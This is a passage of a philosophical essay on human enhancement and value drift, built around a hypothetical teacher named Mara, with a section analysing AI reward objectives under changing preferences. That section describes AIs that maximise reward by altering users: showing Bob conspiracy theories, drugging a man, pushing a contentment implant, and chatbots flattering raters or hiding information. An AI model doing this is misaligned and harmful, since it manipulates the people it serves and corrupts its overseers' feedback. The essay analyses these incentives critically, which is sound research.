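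### How stable adults' values are

No one has yet enhanced people repeatedly, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of how values change in ordinary adult life. That evidence is thin because, as *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* points out, most studies compare people of different ages at a single time, so they can't separate the effects of growing older from those of growing up in a different era.

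Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They compared how each person ranked nine values, such as security and self-direction, at the beginning and at the end. The average score was 0.61, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Baby boomers scored 0.64 and Millennials, the youngest group, 0.48. The Millennials came to care more about security and independence and less about excitement and social recognition. However, there were only 106 of them, and the study covered only the 24% of the original panel who had answered every survey.

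In the same study, Leijen and colleagues also measured how well people kept their positions relative to one another on each value, which is more informative about whether changes accumulate. The average correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, one to three years later, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If each survey's answers had depended only on the previous survey's, the twelve-year correlation would have been roughly 0.02, the product of six correlations of about 0.53. Most of the movement from one survey to the next must therefore have been temporary change or measurement error, alongside slower, lasting change.

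Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached a similar conclusion about Americans. They took 183 questions that the General Social Survey had asked each of three panels three times over about four years. For each question and panel, they compared a model in which people return to a settled baseline with one in which their changes last. The baseline model fitted better in 71% of cases and the lasting-change model in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Only three questions, about reading newspapers, keeping a gun at home and going to bars, showed lasting change in every panel. The method can't show how many people changed for good, and four years is a short time.

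Researchers who follow people for longer find more change. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed 18 years of data on 1,209 highly educated German peace activists and 26 years of data on 19,566 people from the general population. All the groups of values they measured kept changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes growing evidence from long-running panels that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

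These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, which covers 609 survey items from five countries, finds that change within a person is common but usually small. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) likewise finds that values and social attitudes are fairly stable but change gradually.

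In the model's terms, ordinary adults behave as if each had her own version of the first rule. Events shift a person's answers, but the answers drift back towards her own baseline, which moves slowly and mostly before she is 40. Each person's answers therefore settle, but people don't come to agree with one another.

We have little reason to assume enhancement would preserve this pattern. An implant that acts on the brain could move the baseline itself. Settling down may also depend on an ageing brain, or on having a fixed job and family. Someone who lived for a thousand years with the flexibility of a twenty-year-old might never settle down, and no study can follow anyone past a human lifespan.

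### Why stability is not a sign of being right

The condition E(v) = v tests values only by their own standards. The woman whose implant makes her rate any life at 20 passes, since she would see nothing to improve. So does a follower who wants only what his leader wants, as long as the leader never tells him to change. Under the second rule above, both 0 and 1 are stable, so a Mara who cares only about mathematics and a Mara who cares only about teaching would each be satisfied with her own values. Stability can't show which of them is right, or whether both have lost something.

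Mistakes can also become permanent. Someone who values both her community's traditions and her own freedom has to keep balancing them, and dropping either would permanently end the conflict. If each enhancement introduces small errors, one may eventually remove a value altogether, and the simpler person who remains will not miss it. Under the second rule, a lost value can be hard to recover. If Mara had reached 0 and somehow regained enough concern for teaching to put her at 0.05, the next round would cut it to 0.007.

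A single end point for everyone would not prove much either, because the end point depends on the process. If the maker of the implants in the first rule replaced 0.2 with 0.4, everyone would converge on 0.8 instead of 0.4 and be just as content there. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from processes that could easily have led to different values. If people with different starting values used devices from rival makers in different orders and still came to hold the same values, a maker's design or an accident of timing would be less likely to explain the agreement. The people might still share a flaw that every such device causes, such as a loss of empathy.

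Instability doesn't show that a person is mistaken, either. Someone who keeps revising her values may be learning, and someone who has stopped may only have lost the ability to notice what is wrong with her values. If Mara the mathematician wants no further change for ten years, her AI can reasonably make longer plans for her, such as buying a house near the institute, but it can't conclude that she was wrong to love teaching.

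## Choosing where to stop

If Mara keeps enhancing herself, her values may never settle, or may settle somewhere she would not now accept. To avoid becoming someone she would now find appalling, she needs a rule for when to stop. She might continue for as long as she approves of each change, but that rule could lead her to any values at all.

Suppose someone scores how much she cares about something and accepts any enhancement that moves the score by up to 0.1. She measures each change from her current score, so she could approve twenty enhancements in a row that each raise it by 0.1. The score would then have moved by 2, twenty times as far as her original self would have accepted. Smaller steps only slow this down, because n steps of size d can still move the score by n × d. The total stays small only if the steps shrink quickly enough, and she has no particular reason to expect that.

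Approval would carry over from one self to the next if every self applied the same fixed standard. If Mara at every stage refused to let her concern for her pupils fall below a certain level, no series of approved changes could take it lower. But if each self asks only whether the next change is small, she compares it only with her current self, and small changes can add up to a large one.

This kind of drift is not always bad. Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, asks whether beings who could alter their own deep structure should trust themselves to do it. In a passage in *Suber the ethics of deep self modification*, he imagines a machine that looks for the secret of joy and concludes, like some Greek sages, that tranquillity is better, which he counts as learning. Another machine hopes to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends. Each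 machine might have approved of every step, so we can't use approval to tell which of them learned something.

### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger Scott Alexander tells a story about this in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then they offer him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very peaceful, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts.

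Suppose Gandhi would be willing to take five of these pills and stop at 95% of his original pacifism. The 95% Gandhi then decides whether to take a sixth, and he minds killing slightly less than the original did. If every Gandhi is comfortable becoming 5 points less pacifist, the 95% Gandhi will take five more pills, the 90% Gandhi will do the same, and eventually he will be killing people.

Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but then he would give up five million dollars for charity to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that Gandhi fix a limit in advance, either by swearing to take only five pills or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line.

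He uses the same trick to stop playing a computer game at midnight. Ten more minutes always seem worth it at midnight, and they will seem worth it again at 12:10, so he treats the choice as one between stopping at midnight and playing until morning.

The friend matters because the 95% Gandhi would like to move the limit to 90%, and he may not care much about an old oath. Parfit's Russian nobleman also tried to bind his later self, but his wife had good reason to release him if his later self was thinking clearly. Gandhi's arrangement is easier to defend because he risks only his own possessions. Mara could similarly put some of her savings into a trust that pays her an income while she stays within her limit. A later Mara who wanted the next enhancement badly enough could still have it, but she would lose the income.

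### Four enhancements for Mara

Suppose Mara gets three smaller enhancements before her reasoning implant. She rates how much she cares whether children learn to read on a scale from 0 to 10, and she starts at 8.

| Enhancement | Effect on her motives | Concern afterwards | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience drug | She enjoys helping slow learners | 9 | Yes |
| Memory implant | Lessons start to feel repetitive | 7 | Yes |
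| Concentration implant | She finds interruptions hard to bear | 5 | Yes |
| Reasoning implant | Mathematics absorbs her | 3 | No |

The first three are moderate enhancements, and the fourth is radical. Suppose each version of Mara will accept an enhancement that lowers this concern by up to 2 points from its level when she decides. Six stopping rules then give these results.

| Rule | What she ends up with | Concern | Why she stops there |
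|---|---|---|---|
| A limit of 2 points of movement, up or down | Patience drug | 9 | The memory implant would bring the total to 3 |
| A veto for the first self | Patience drug, memory implant | 7 | The teacher refuses anything below 6 |
| Reversible changes only, with a month unenhanced after each | Patience drug, memory implant | 7 | She tries the concentration implant, but once she is back at 8 she won't resume it |
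| Her own review after each moderate step | The first three | 5 | The reasoning implant is radical |
| Each self approves the next step | All four | 3 | She would refuse only a fifth that cost more than 2 points |
| No rule | All four | 3 | Nothing would stop her |

### When the first self decides

Only the veto guarantees that Mara never gets values the teacher would have rejected. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) defends something close to it. He imagines seven successive versions of himself, each with the values the previous one was led to adopt. The first wants to be more altruistic, later ones extend their concern to more and more kinds of things, and the last values objects so much that he wants to destroy all life, because living things destroy objects. Armstrong argues that even though he would have chosen this path himself, he must choose a different one now that he knows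 where it leads. He wants his initial values to win whenever later ones conflict with them greatly.

It is harder to say which step was wrong. In the discussion of *Mahatma Armstrong*, one reader imagines showing an AI the series as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one. He isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him smarter, and it asks him how to tell which upgrades are safe.

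The veto also blocks moral progress. Another reader points out that a committed racist would reject every version of himself who had outgrown his racism. Similarly, children who noticed that adults care more about work than play might look for a way to avoid growing up. We could detect this failure by looking at the first self's reasons. For example, the veto has failed in this way if the teacher objects to a change because of a factual mistake and her veto still stands after someone corrects it.

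One proposed fix is to have the first self and the last self debate, and to accept the last self's values only if the first is convinced. But a much cleverer self might win by manipulation. The participants suggest forbidding any tactic that either side would consider unfair if it knew all the facts, or allowing only written statements. Even then, a racist first self might remain unconvinced, and the person who proposed the debate accepts that. Another reader thinks the first self should have no vote until it has worked through all the arguments. For Mara, though, working through them might itself change her, as the novel in Carlsmith's example turns altruists into egoists.

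After the first enhancement, the teacher is no longer there to use her veto, so the AI would have to predict what she would say. A fixed limit avoids this, because the AI only has to measure how far Mara has moved. But the result depends on how it measures that distance. In the table, the patience drug uses up half of Mara's limit, even though she is glad of the change. If she took the memory implant first and it had the same effect, she would end at 6 with no room left for the drug. If the limit counted only her distance from 8, she could have both.

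A limit on a score also doesn't prevent changes that the score doesn't measure. Mara could keep a score of 8 while losing all interest in her friends, and they would probably notice before the AI did. One of Armstrong's readers suggests limiting the number of steps to two or three and letting the person raise the number later. That would control the drift only if the steps were small. Even then, Mara could go as far as she liked if she could keep raising the number.

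### When each self decides

Mara takes all four enhancements if each self only has to approve the next step. A reply to Carlsmith's essay suggested this rule for imagined selves. The rule fits the argument that people can choose only by their current values, and it spares Mara from predicting what she will want several enhancements from now. It also prevents sudden leaps, since the teacher would refuse an implant that took her from 8 to 3 at once. According to the same reply, the method would probably lose its value after the first few steps had dealt with the most obvious problems.

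Mara's AI can show her the drift by reading her the teacher's recorded reasons before each new enhancement, and by describing the total change as well as the next step. For the concentration implant, it would tell her that the total change is from 8 to 5 and the next step is from 7 to 5. If the gap keeps growing in one direction, that is a warning, but the decision is still hers.

Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes something like Blackford's moderate steps and stocktakes for a whole society. Each generation would add one set of moderate enhancements, then wait while scientists watched for problems and the public debated whether to continue. People could withdraw at any point. If the only available next step were radical, they should not take it.

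Brennan measures moderation against what a person was like at about age two, and would give some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, when people have few settled values to lose. On this plan, Mara would never get the reasoning implant, but her descendants might be born with something like it. Brennan admits that people could eventually become unable to relate to their unenhanced ancestors without any individual having suffered a loss. The reply is that each generation could stop if things were getting worse. But each would judge by the values it grew up with, so the chain of approvals would still continue over many lifetimes.

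The pauses help with side effects that take years to appear. They help less if enhancement has a tipping point, where one more small step causes a sudden large change. Brennan thinks the pauses make this risk low and manageable, but does not claim they eliminate it.

The boundary of radical enhancement is also vague, like the number of grains of sand that make a heap. Brennan rightly replies that we can recognise a radical enhancement, such as living for 1,000 years, without knowing exactly where radical begins. But a person deciding whether to stop will often be near the border, where a definite limit like Gandhi's five pills is more useful. A series of reviews that always ended in approval would be a bad sign, especially if all the reviewers had already had the enhancement.

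### When Mara can go back

A reader of the post about Suber's essay proposes a stricter set of precautions for anyone modifying themselves:

- Make only changes that are fully reversible.
- Have someone else enforce a reversal after a short, fixed time.
- Afterwards, study the memories and recordings from the altered period.
- Never commit to a permanent change.
- Keep copies of earlier selves, if possible, and let them veto new changes.

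Mara can't store copies of herself, but a month with her devices off is a reasonable substitute. She would then decide for herself, so the AI wouldn't need to predict her answer. She would also know much more than she did the first time, because she would have lived the enhanced life.

The method fails if switching off the devices doesn't return Mara to the teacher she was. She may have spent years making new friends and losing touch with her old colleagues, and her brain may have adapted to the implants. If she scores 7 with everything off, when she used to score 8, some of the change has become permanent. She might also keep postponing the month off, which would itself be a warning. A self-binding directive would not solve this, since a competent Mara could refuse to switch off.

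The reader who proposed the precautions also worries that an altered self could add new versions through many harmless-looking changes until the new versions outvoted the old copies. Keeping an old self alive for centuries as a safeguard might also be cruel.

People who have not had the enhancement can provide another check. Mara's sister would notice if Mara stopped asking about her pupils, although she might not understand Mara's reasons and would tend to prefer the old Mara. The AI should therefore treat the sister's alarm as a reason to pause and investigate, without giving her the final decision.

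### No limit at all

Some people expect enhancement to go well without a stopping rule. The 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that most people, including dictators, would end up wanting a world full of flourishing beings if they could make themselves wiser and learn anything they liked. CEV is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, here applied to one man. The essay attributes much of dictators' cruelty to the demands of staying in power, and imagines Putin free of them. Some commenters reply that many people enjoy dominating others and might still endorse doing so after long reflection.

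The essay accepts that people's values might diverge a great deal, and mainly compares the result with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. Mara is choosing between further enhancement and a life she already thinks good, so she needs more reassurance than that comparison gives. She may also face outside pressure if the mathematics institute expects its staff to upgrade. If things went wrong, she might never find out, because the last Mara could be content with the result.

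### Whether the starting point is arbitrary

Any limit gives special weight to the values Mara holds when she sets it. At nineteen she might have found schoolteaching dull, and a limit set then could have kept her from becoming a teacher. One of Armstrong's readers imagines an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because he expects women to get them next. His prediction would have been correct, but he would still have been wrong to resist the changes.

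Refusing to set a limit doesn't avoid this problem. Mara's final values would then depend on which devices reached the market first, how their makers designed them and what her employer demanded, and none of these is a better basis for setting her values than her own choice. The teacher's values also matter in a way that the nineteen-year-old's do not, because the teacher is the one consenting to the first operation. The exact limit of 2 points is arbitrary, but that is not a reason to have no limit.

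Mara could also correct a limit that is too strict more easily than the lack of one, because she can loosen a strict limit later, but without any limit she may become someone who doesn't want one. This argument works only if she can revise the limit, since a permanent one would lock in anyone's values, including a bigot's. But if each enhanced Mara could revise it as she pleased, the drift would start again.

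She could deal with both problems by allowing herself to raise the limit only after a year without new enhancements, with her existing devices switched off and her reasons written down. A bigot under the same rule could also raise a limit he had come to regret. The AI should suggest this before the first enhancement, while the original teacher can still agree to it.

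## Writing the choice into an AI's objective

So far, Mara's AI has considered each request as it comes, like a careful adviser. But developers often shape an AI's behaviour by training it to maximise a score, called a reward. To make the AI follow one of the rules for changing values in this way, a developer has to turn that rule into a reward. The AI may then earn the reward in ways the developer never intended, including by changing Mara.

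### A model in which the reward can change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, collects a reward and moves the world into a new state. The reward function, which gives the value of each step, stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

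- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

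A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. It is optimal for a given θ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward under R_θ. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. Mara's situation is ambiguous because the teacher's optimal policy keeps her in the classroom and the mathematician's optimal policy takes her out.

Even if the developer treated Mara's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, they would still have to specify which version of Mara scores each year.

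### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers when the AI stops.

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's score in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's score as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

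Suppose the AI adds up the score Bob gives at each moment. Showing him the conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100(H − 2) over H steps, while doing nothing totals 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, by 20 to 0. Showing him the conspiracy theories scores higher over three steps, by 100 to 30, and over ten steps, by 800 to 100.

Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob couldn't settle the matter by scoring becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 to reflect how bad it is. The other Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

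They also apply the same numbers to a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of nudging Diana, yet an objective that depends only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. The scores in Mara's table could also describe a selfish man considering a drug that would make him generous. Deciding whether a change is acceptable therefore requires information that the scores leave out, such as how the change came about and what the new preferences are.

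### The poet who hates being a poet

A second example adapts a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He never tries if left alone, but if his AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, scoring each step at −10.

An AI that maximises the score of the original, ambitious Derek will encourage him to write forever. This changes his mind about poetry, but only as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted, and the change itself does not raise the AI's score. An AI that maximises the final Derek's score behaves even more strangely. Its best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that his ambition returns and a Derek who admires poets judges the whole episode.

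Mara could end up like Derek if an implant made her a much better teacher but left her bored by children. An AI that followed her original values would recommend the implant and then keep her in a classroom she had come to dread.

### Eight objectives

The eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare are all objectives that a developer might choose.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | How it goes wrong |
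|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score from the person as she is at that step | It rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | Every step's score from the person as she is at the end | It ignores all her earlier selves, so the AI only has to win over the last one |
| Initial reward | Every step's score from the person as she was at the start | It can hold her to old values, or make her miserable in their service |
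| Natural-shift reward | Each step's score from the person she would have been by then without the AI | It gives up on helping her become better than that, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her values to develop as they would have without the AI | It often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The current step's score only | It can still favour influence that pays off at once, and it makes the AI less capable |
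| Privileged reward | Every step's score from one chosen version of her | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still turn her into someone else |
| Every-self rule | No total. Every self she could reach must expect at least as much as from inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none | Often only inaction qualifies |

Initial reward is the present-values rule, final reward is the enhanced-values rule, and privileged reward covers the idealised-values rule, including coherent extrapolated volition. Pettigrew's weighted average is not on the list, but it has the same problem, since an AI maximising it would push the implant once the weight on the later self passed 0.375.

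Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this training to final reward. A chatbot trained this way can score well by flattering the people who rate it or by hiding information from them.

The every-self rule does sometimes recommend action. In another example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore lets the AI encourage either career.

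### Why a long horizon favours changing people

An AI's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple case, in which a person has two possible sets of values, nothing happens by chance, and she can't change back once her values have changed. If the best average score per step that she could give by her new values is higher than the best she could give by her original ones, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her values.

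The theorem holds because the loss from the change counts only once, while the higher scores continue. Mara would score her life at 20 a year as a mathematician and 10 a year as a teacher. Even if the operation were so unpleasant that it took 1,000 points off her total, the extra 10 points a year would make up for it after 100 years. A loss that large would protect someone with an ordinary lifespan from being changed, but not someone who was going to live for centuries.

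It also matters that she can't change back. A permanent implant needs to work only once, while an AI would have to keep renewing an effect as brief as the one Rahman and colleagues measured.

Shortening the horizon is not a general solution. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead is the most likely to choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might let a system learn that addicting users increases its reward.

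It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Some recommender systems pick whichever video they predict will lead to the most viewing in the whole session. Such a system chooses only one video at a time, but if engineers keep retraining it on the results, its choices should approach those of a system that plans ahead.

### Ten years of Mara's life

Suppose Mara's AI is deciding whether to get her the implant now, and it counts the next ten years.

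| Objective | Ten years with the implant | Ten years of teaching | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 40 | 100 | Refuses |
| Real-time reward | 200 | 100 | Pushes the implant |
| Final reward | 200 | 100 | Pushes the implant |
| Every-self rule | 40 for the teacher, 200 for the mathematician | 100 for the teacher, 20 for the mathematician | Refuses, because the teacher would lose |

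None of these AIs behaves well. Two would push Mara whether or not she asked, and the two that refuse would do so even if she understood the risk to her ends and asked anyway, because the scores measure how her life goes and give no weight to her right to choose it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to represent what people think about being influenced.

The every-self rule also gives odd results after the operation. If nobody can undo the implant, the mathematician is the only self Mara can reach, and the AI can serve her. If surgeons can switch it off, the teacher is reachable again and regains her veto. Suppose the teacher scores continued payments to the school library at 5 and stopping them at 0. Inaction leaves her old standing order in place, so the AI would keep paying even if the mathematician told it to stop. A reversible implant is safer for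 Mara, but under this rule it would give her less control over her money.

Three of the objectives (natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward and the every-self rule) depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. In that case, Mara might find a clinic herself. Her values would then change without the AI's help, and natural-shift reward would use the mathematician's scores from the operation onwards and favour the implant. Nobody can say with confidence what someone would do without an AI that has run her calendar and savings for years.

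### The cheapest way to satisfy someone

Suppose Mara's AI can also choose which of three implants to suggest. The first makes her a better teacher without changing her ends, so she scores each year at 13. The second makes her love mathematics, and she then has a 70% chance of a post at the institute. She would score each year at 20 with the post and at 5 without it. The third makes her content with anything, so she scores any year at 20, though her current self would score that life at 3.

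| Implant | Ten years, scored by Mara as she will be | Ten years, scored by Mara as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | 130 | 130 |
| Love of mathematics | 155 | 40 |
| Contentment with anything | 200 | 30 |

Real-time reward ranks the implants in the opposite order to Mara's present values. The contentment implant comes first partly because it removes the need to find her a job she likes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had already warned that an AI trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Most AI systems can do this only through what they show and say to people. An AI that also supplies enhancements could do it directly, and its developer might make money by selling the implant.

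The AI could also make a change that no version of the person wanted. Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example, which a mood drug can illustrate. A sober man scores a day without the drug at 5 and a day when the AI gives it to him at 0. While the last dose is still working, he scores everything 20 points higher, so a day without a new dose gets 25 and a day with one gets 20. He prefers not to be given the drug whether he is sober or drugged. But over ten days, doing nothing totals 50, while dosing him on the first nine days totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The AI would drug him because it adds his sober and drugged scores together as if a point meant the same in both.

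This can happen even if the AI doesn't set out to manipulate anyone. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective makes the person's values develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. That definition includes side effects, as in Derek's case, so a developer can't rule out the problem by checking that no part of the program is designed to change the user.

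### Lock-in as a design fault

Initial reward seems to avoid these dangers, since the AI gains nothing from raising the scores a later self would give. The main fault of initial reward is lock-in, which keeps a person at the values she had when the AI learned them. If the AI learned Bob's values while he was a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovered by chance, the AI's best policy would be to draw him back in. Asking him again every few months might not help, because he would probably say he likes the state the AI has kept him in.

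Lock-in can also work by restricting what a person tries. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a human and a robot make onion soup, and the human comes to enjoy whichever task he does. At first he cares only about delivering soups, but if he puts one onion in a pot, he will start to like handling onions, and the results will score lower by his original goal. The robot's best policy is to stop him from adding the onion, even when it would help them both. Mara's AI could do the same by never mentioning a mathematics lecture that might interest her.

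An AI that learned Mara's values a year after the operation would have the same fault. It would lock in her values as a mathematician, and would work against her if she tired of theorems at sixty.

The paper's appendix includes a version of initial reward that avoids much of this. At every step, the AI scores the whole future by the person's current values and then plans again. When the teacher asks about the implant, it compares 4 with 10 and advises against it. Once Mara is a mathematician, it compares 20 with 2 and helps her join the institute. The arguments about present values support both responses.

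It still goes wrong in some cases. It would urge Derek to write, let him stop once he hated it, and urge him again when his ambition came back. It would also keep serving Bob after someone else had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. And if it only adds up scores, it would refuse an informed Mara who insisted on the operation. A developer would need to add a rule that a competent user's decision about her own life overrides the total.

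### Limits on influence

In a paper for a January 2026 workshop, Kanwal and Tran object that the every-self rule would probably recommend inaction most of the time. They would let the AI pursue the person's wellbeing as well as it can estimate it, within five limits on how it may change her:

- Inner coherence: the AI should not set her short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values against one another beyond a certain amount.
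- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Bounded influence: the AI may move her preferences only so far, and only so fast, from where they would have been under a comparison policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

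The fourth limit would forbid the AI from encouraging Mara's belief that her goals will survive the operation, and the fifth favours a removable implant. The second limit offers weak protection, because the woman who is content with anything would easily pass it.

Bounded influence restrains the AI the most. A cap on the speed of change would rule out an implant that transformed Mara in one afternoon. A cap on the total change is harder to use, because Kanwal and Tran add up the distance at every step. Suppose we measure how much Mara cares about her pupils on a scale from 0 to 10. A drug that raised her concern by one point for sixty years would add 60 points to the total, while an implant that cut it by five points for ten years would add only 50. A small, lasting improvement could therefore exceed the cap when a large, recent loss did not.

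The result also depends on the comparison policy. Kanwal and Tran say that inaction is a reasonable comparison for preventing manipulation, but not when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. They suggest comparing a teaching AI with a human tutor. Mara's AI could estimate how far her values would have moved if a well-informed friend had been advising her. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of each limit open and describe such choices as partly moral.

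### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that a general-purpose AI should aim to follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them, instead of the person's scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI can sometimes follow the preferences someone would have with more information. But when her values really change, the new ones may be no better informed than the old ones. They add that developers already rely partly on such standards, because the people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like them.

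This approach handles Mara's case better than any of the eight objectives. A good assistant doesn't talk a client into surgery on the grounds that she will be delighted afterwards, and doesn't keep managing her affairs by her old preferences once she has competently chosen a different life. The AI also doesn't need to know whether the mathematician's 20 is comparable with the teacher's 10.

The standards for human assistants developed among people whose minds are much alike, and they give no guidance for an assistant whose client can no longer explain her reasons to any unenhanced person. Negotiating new standards might help, but nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so the people most affected could not take part.

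Later work has tried to define what such standards should contain. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a review for the Technical University of Munich, covers several proposals. One, from Edelman and colleagues in 2025, distinguishes thin values, which come with little or no justification, from thick ones, which include the reasons for holding them. An AI that follows thin values may be following the products of addiction or manipulation. Under this proposal, Mara's AI would record both that she wants to leave the classroom and why, and could then check whether she would defend her reasons. Li warns that asking communities to set the standards for AI gives an advantage to those that are already well organised.

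### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, is the philosopher who doubts that idealised selves can settle what a person should value. Under the constitution, Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, her unstated standards, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if users would endorse it on reflection.

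When Mara first asks for the implant, her immediate desire is to find a clinic and her final goal is to teach better. The implant may defeat that goal, and Claude should tell her so. If she still wants the operation, her right to decide is a reason to help her. The guidance is less clear about her long-term flourishing, because the teacher and the mathematician disagree about what that would be.

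The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, included a rule that a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. That rule would cover an AI that promoted implants for its maker's benefit, but it doesn't obviously cover one that aims only to satisfy Mara and does so by changing what satisfies her.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, except where mistakes would be very harmful or flexibility would invite manipulation. Comparing Bob with Diana supports using judgment, since no formula that uses only their scores can treat them differently. Permanent changes to someone's values are a strong candidate for a fixed rule, and a developer could require a model never to recommend one that the user had not asked about.

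Written guidance may also conflict with the reward a model receives in training. If that reward includes users' later ratings, a model can still earn more of it by making users easier to please, whatever its guidelines recommend. A developer could test for this by asking a model to advise simulated users on the three implants above, then checking whether training on their later ratings makes it recommend contentment more often.

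## When some people are enhanced and others are not

An AI that serves many people has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. Enhancement makes this harder because enhanced people may know more and want things more strongly than unenhanced people.

Suppose Mara, now a mathematician, shares a fund with ten unenhanced neighbours. It pays out $110,000 a year, and an AI decides how to spend it. The neighbours want a school library and Mara wants a mathematics centre. Each neighbour gives 1 point to every $1,000 spent on the library, and Mara gives 20 to every $1,000 spent on the centre. Nobody gets anything from the other project. If the AI adds up the points, $1,000 earns 10 points at the library and 20 at the centre, so the AI gives the centre all $110,000 every year.

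Mara might defend this by saying that she knows more than her neighbours, has more at stake, or has a higher moral status because of the implant.

### Knowing more

Suppose Mara works out that the site for the library will flood within ten years. Her neighbours should probably believe her even if they can't follow the calculation. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, compares this kind of trust to his own belief that 0.999… equals 1. The claim still seems absurd to him, but he believes it because people who are much better at mathematics do.

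Once the neighbours believe Mara, they will want to build somewhere else. Their own scores will then reflect what she knows, so the AI doesn't need to give hers extra weight.

The AI can consider, though, as with Fred and the two boxes, whether the neighbours would also prefer the centre if they learned what she knows. If they would, she should tell them. If they would still want the library, their ends differ from hers, and her greater intelligence doesn't show that they are wrong to want children to read.

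Agar would also defer to sincere, cognitively enhanced beings about morality. He relies on Michael Smith's view that a moral claim is true if people would accept it under ideal rationality and information, and he reasons that enhanced people would be closer to that ideal. Even if he is right, this only gives the neighbours a reason to trust Mara's moral judgments, and her wish for a mathematics centre is not a moral judgment.

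Enhanced people may also want different things from one another. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how much people's values differ, and whether they would still agree after an enormous increase in power and long reflection. He is responding to Yudkowsky's fear that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would create a future that is worthless to us. If slight differences matter that much, Carlsmith points out, people have reason to fear one another too. People share bodies, genes and ways of thinking that an AI lacks, but he thinks nobody has shown that this would keep them in agreement after such extreme changes.

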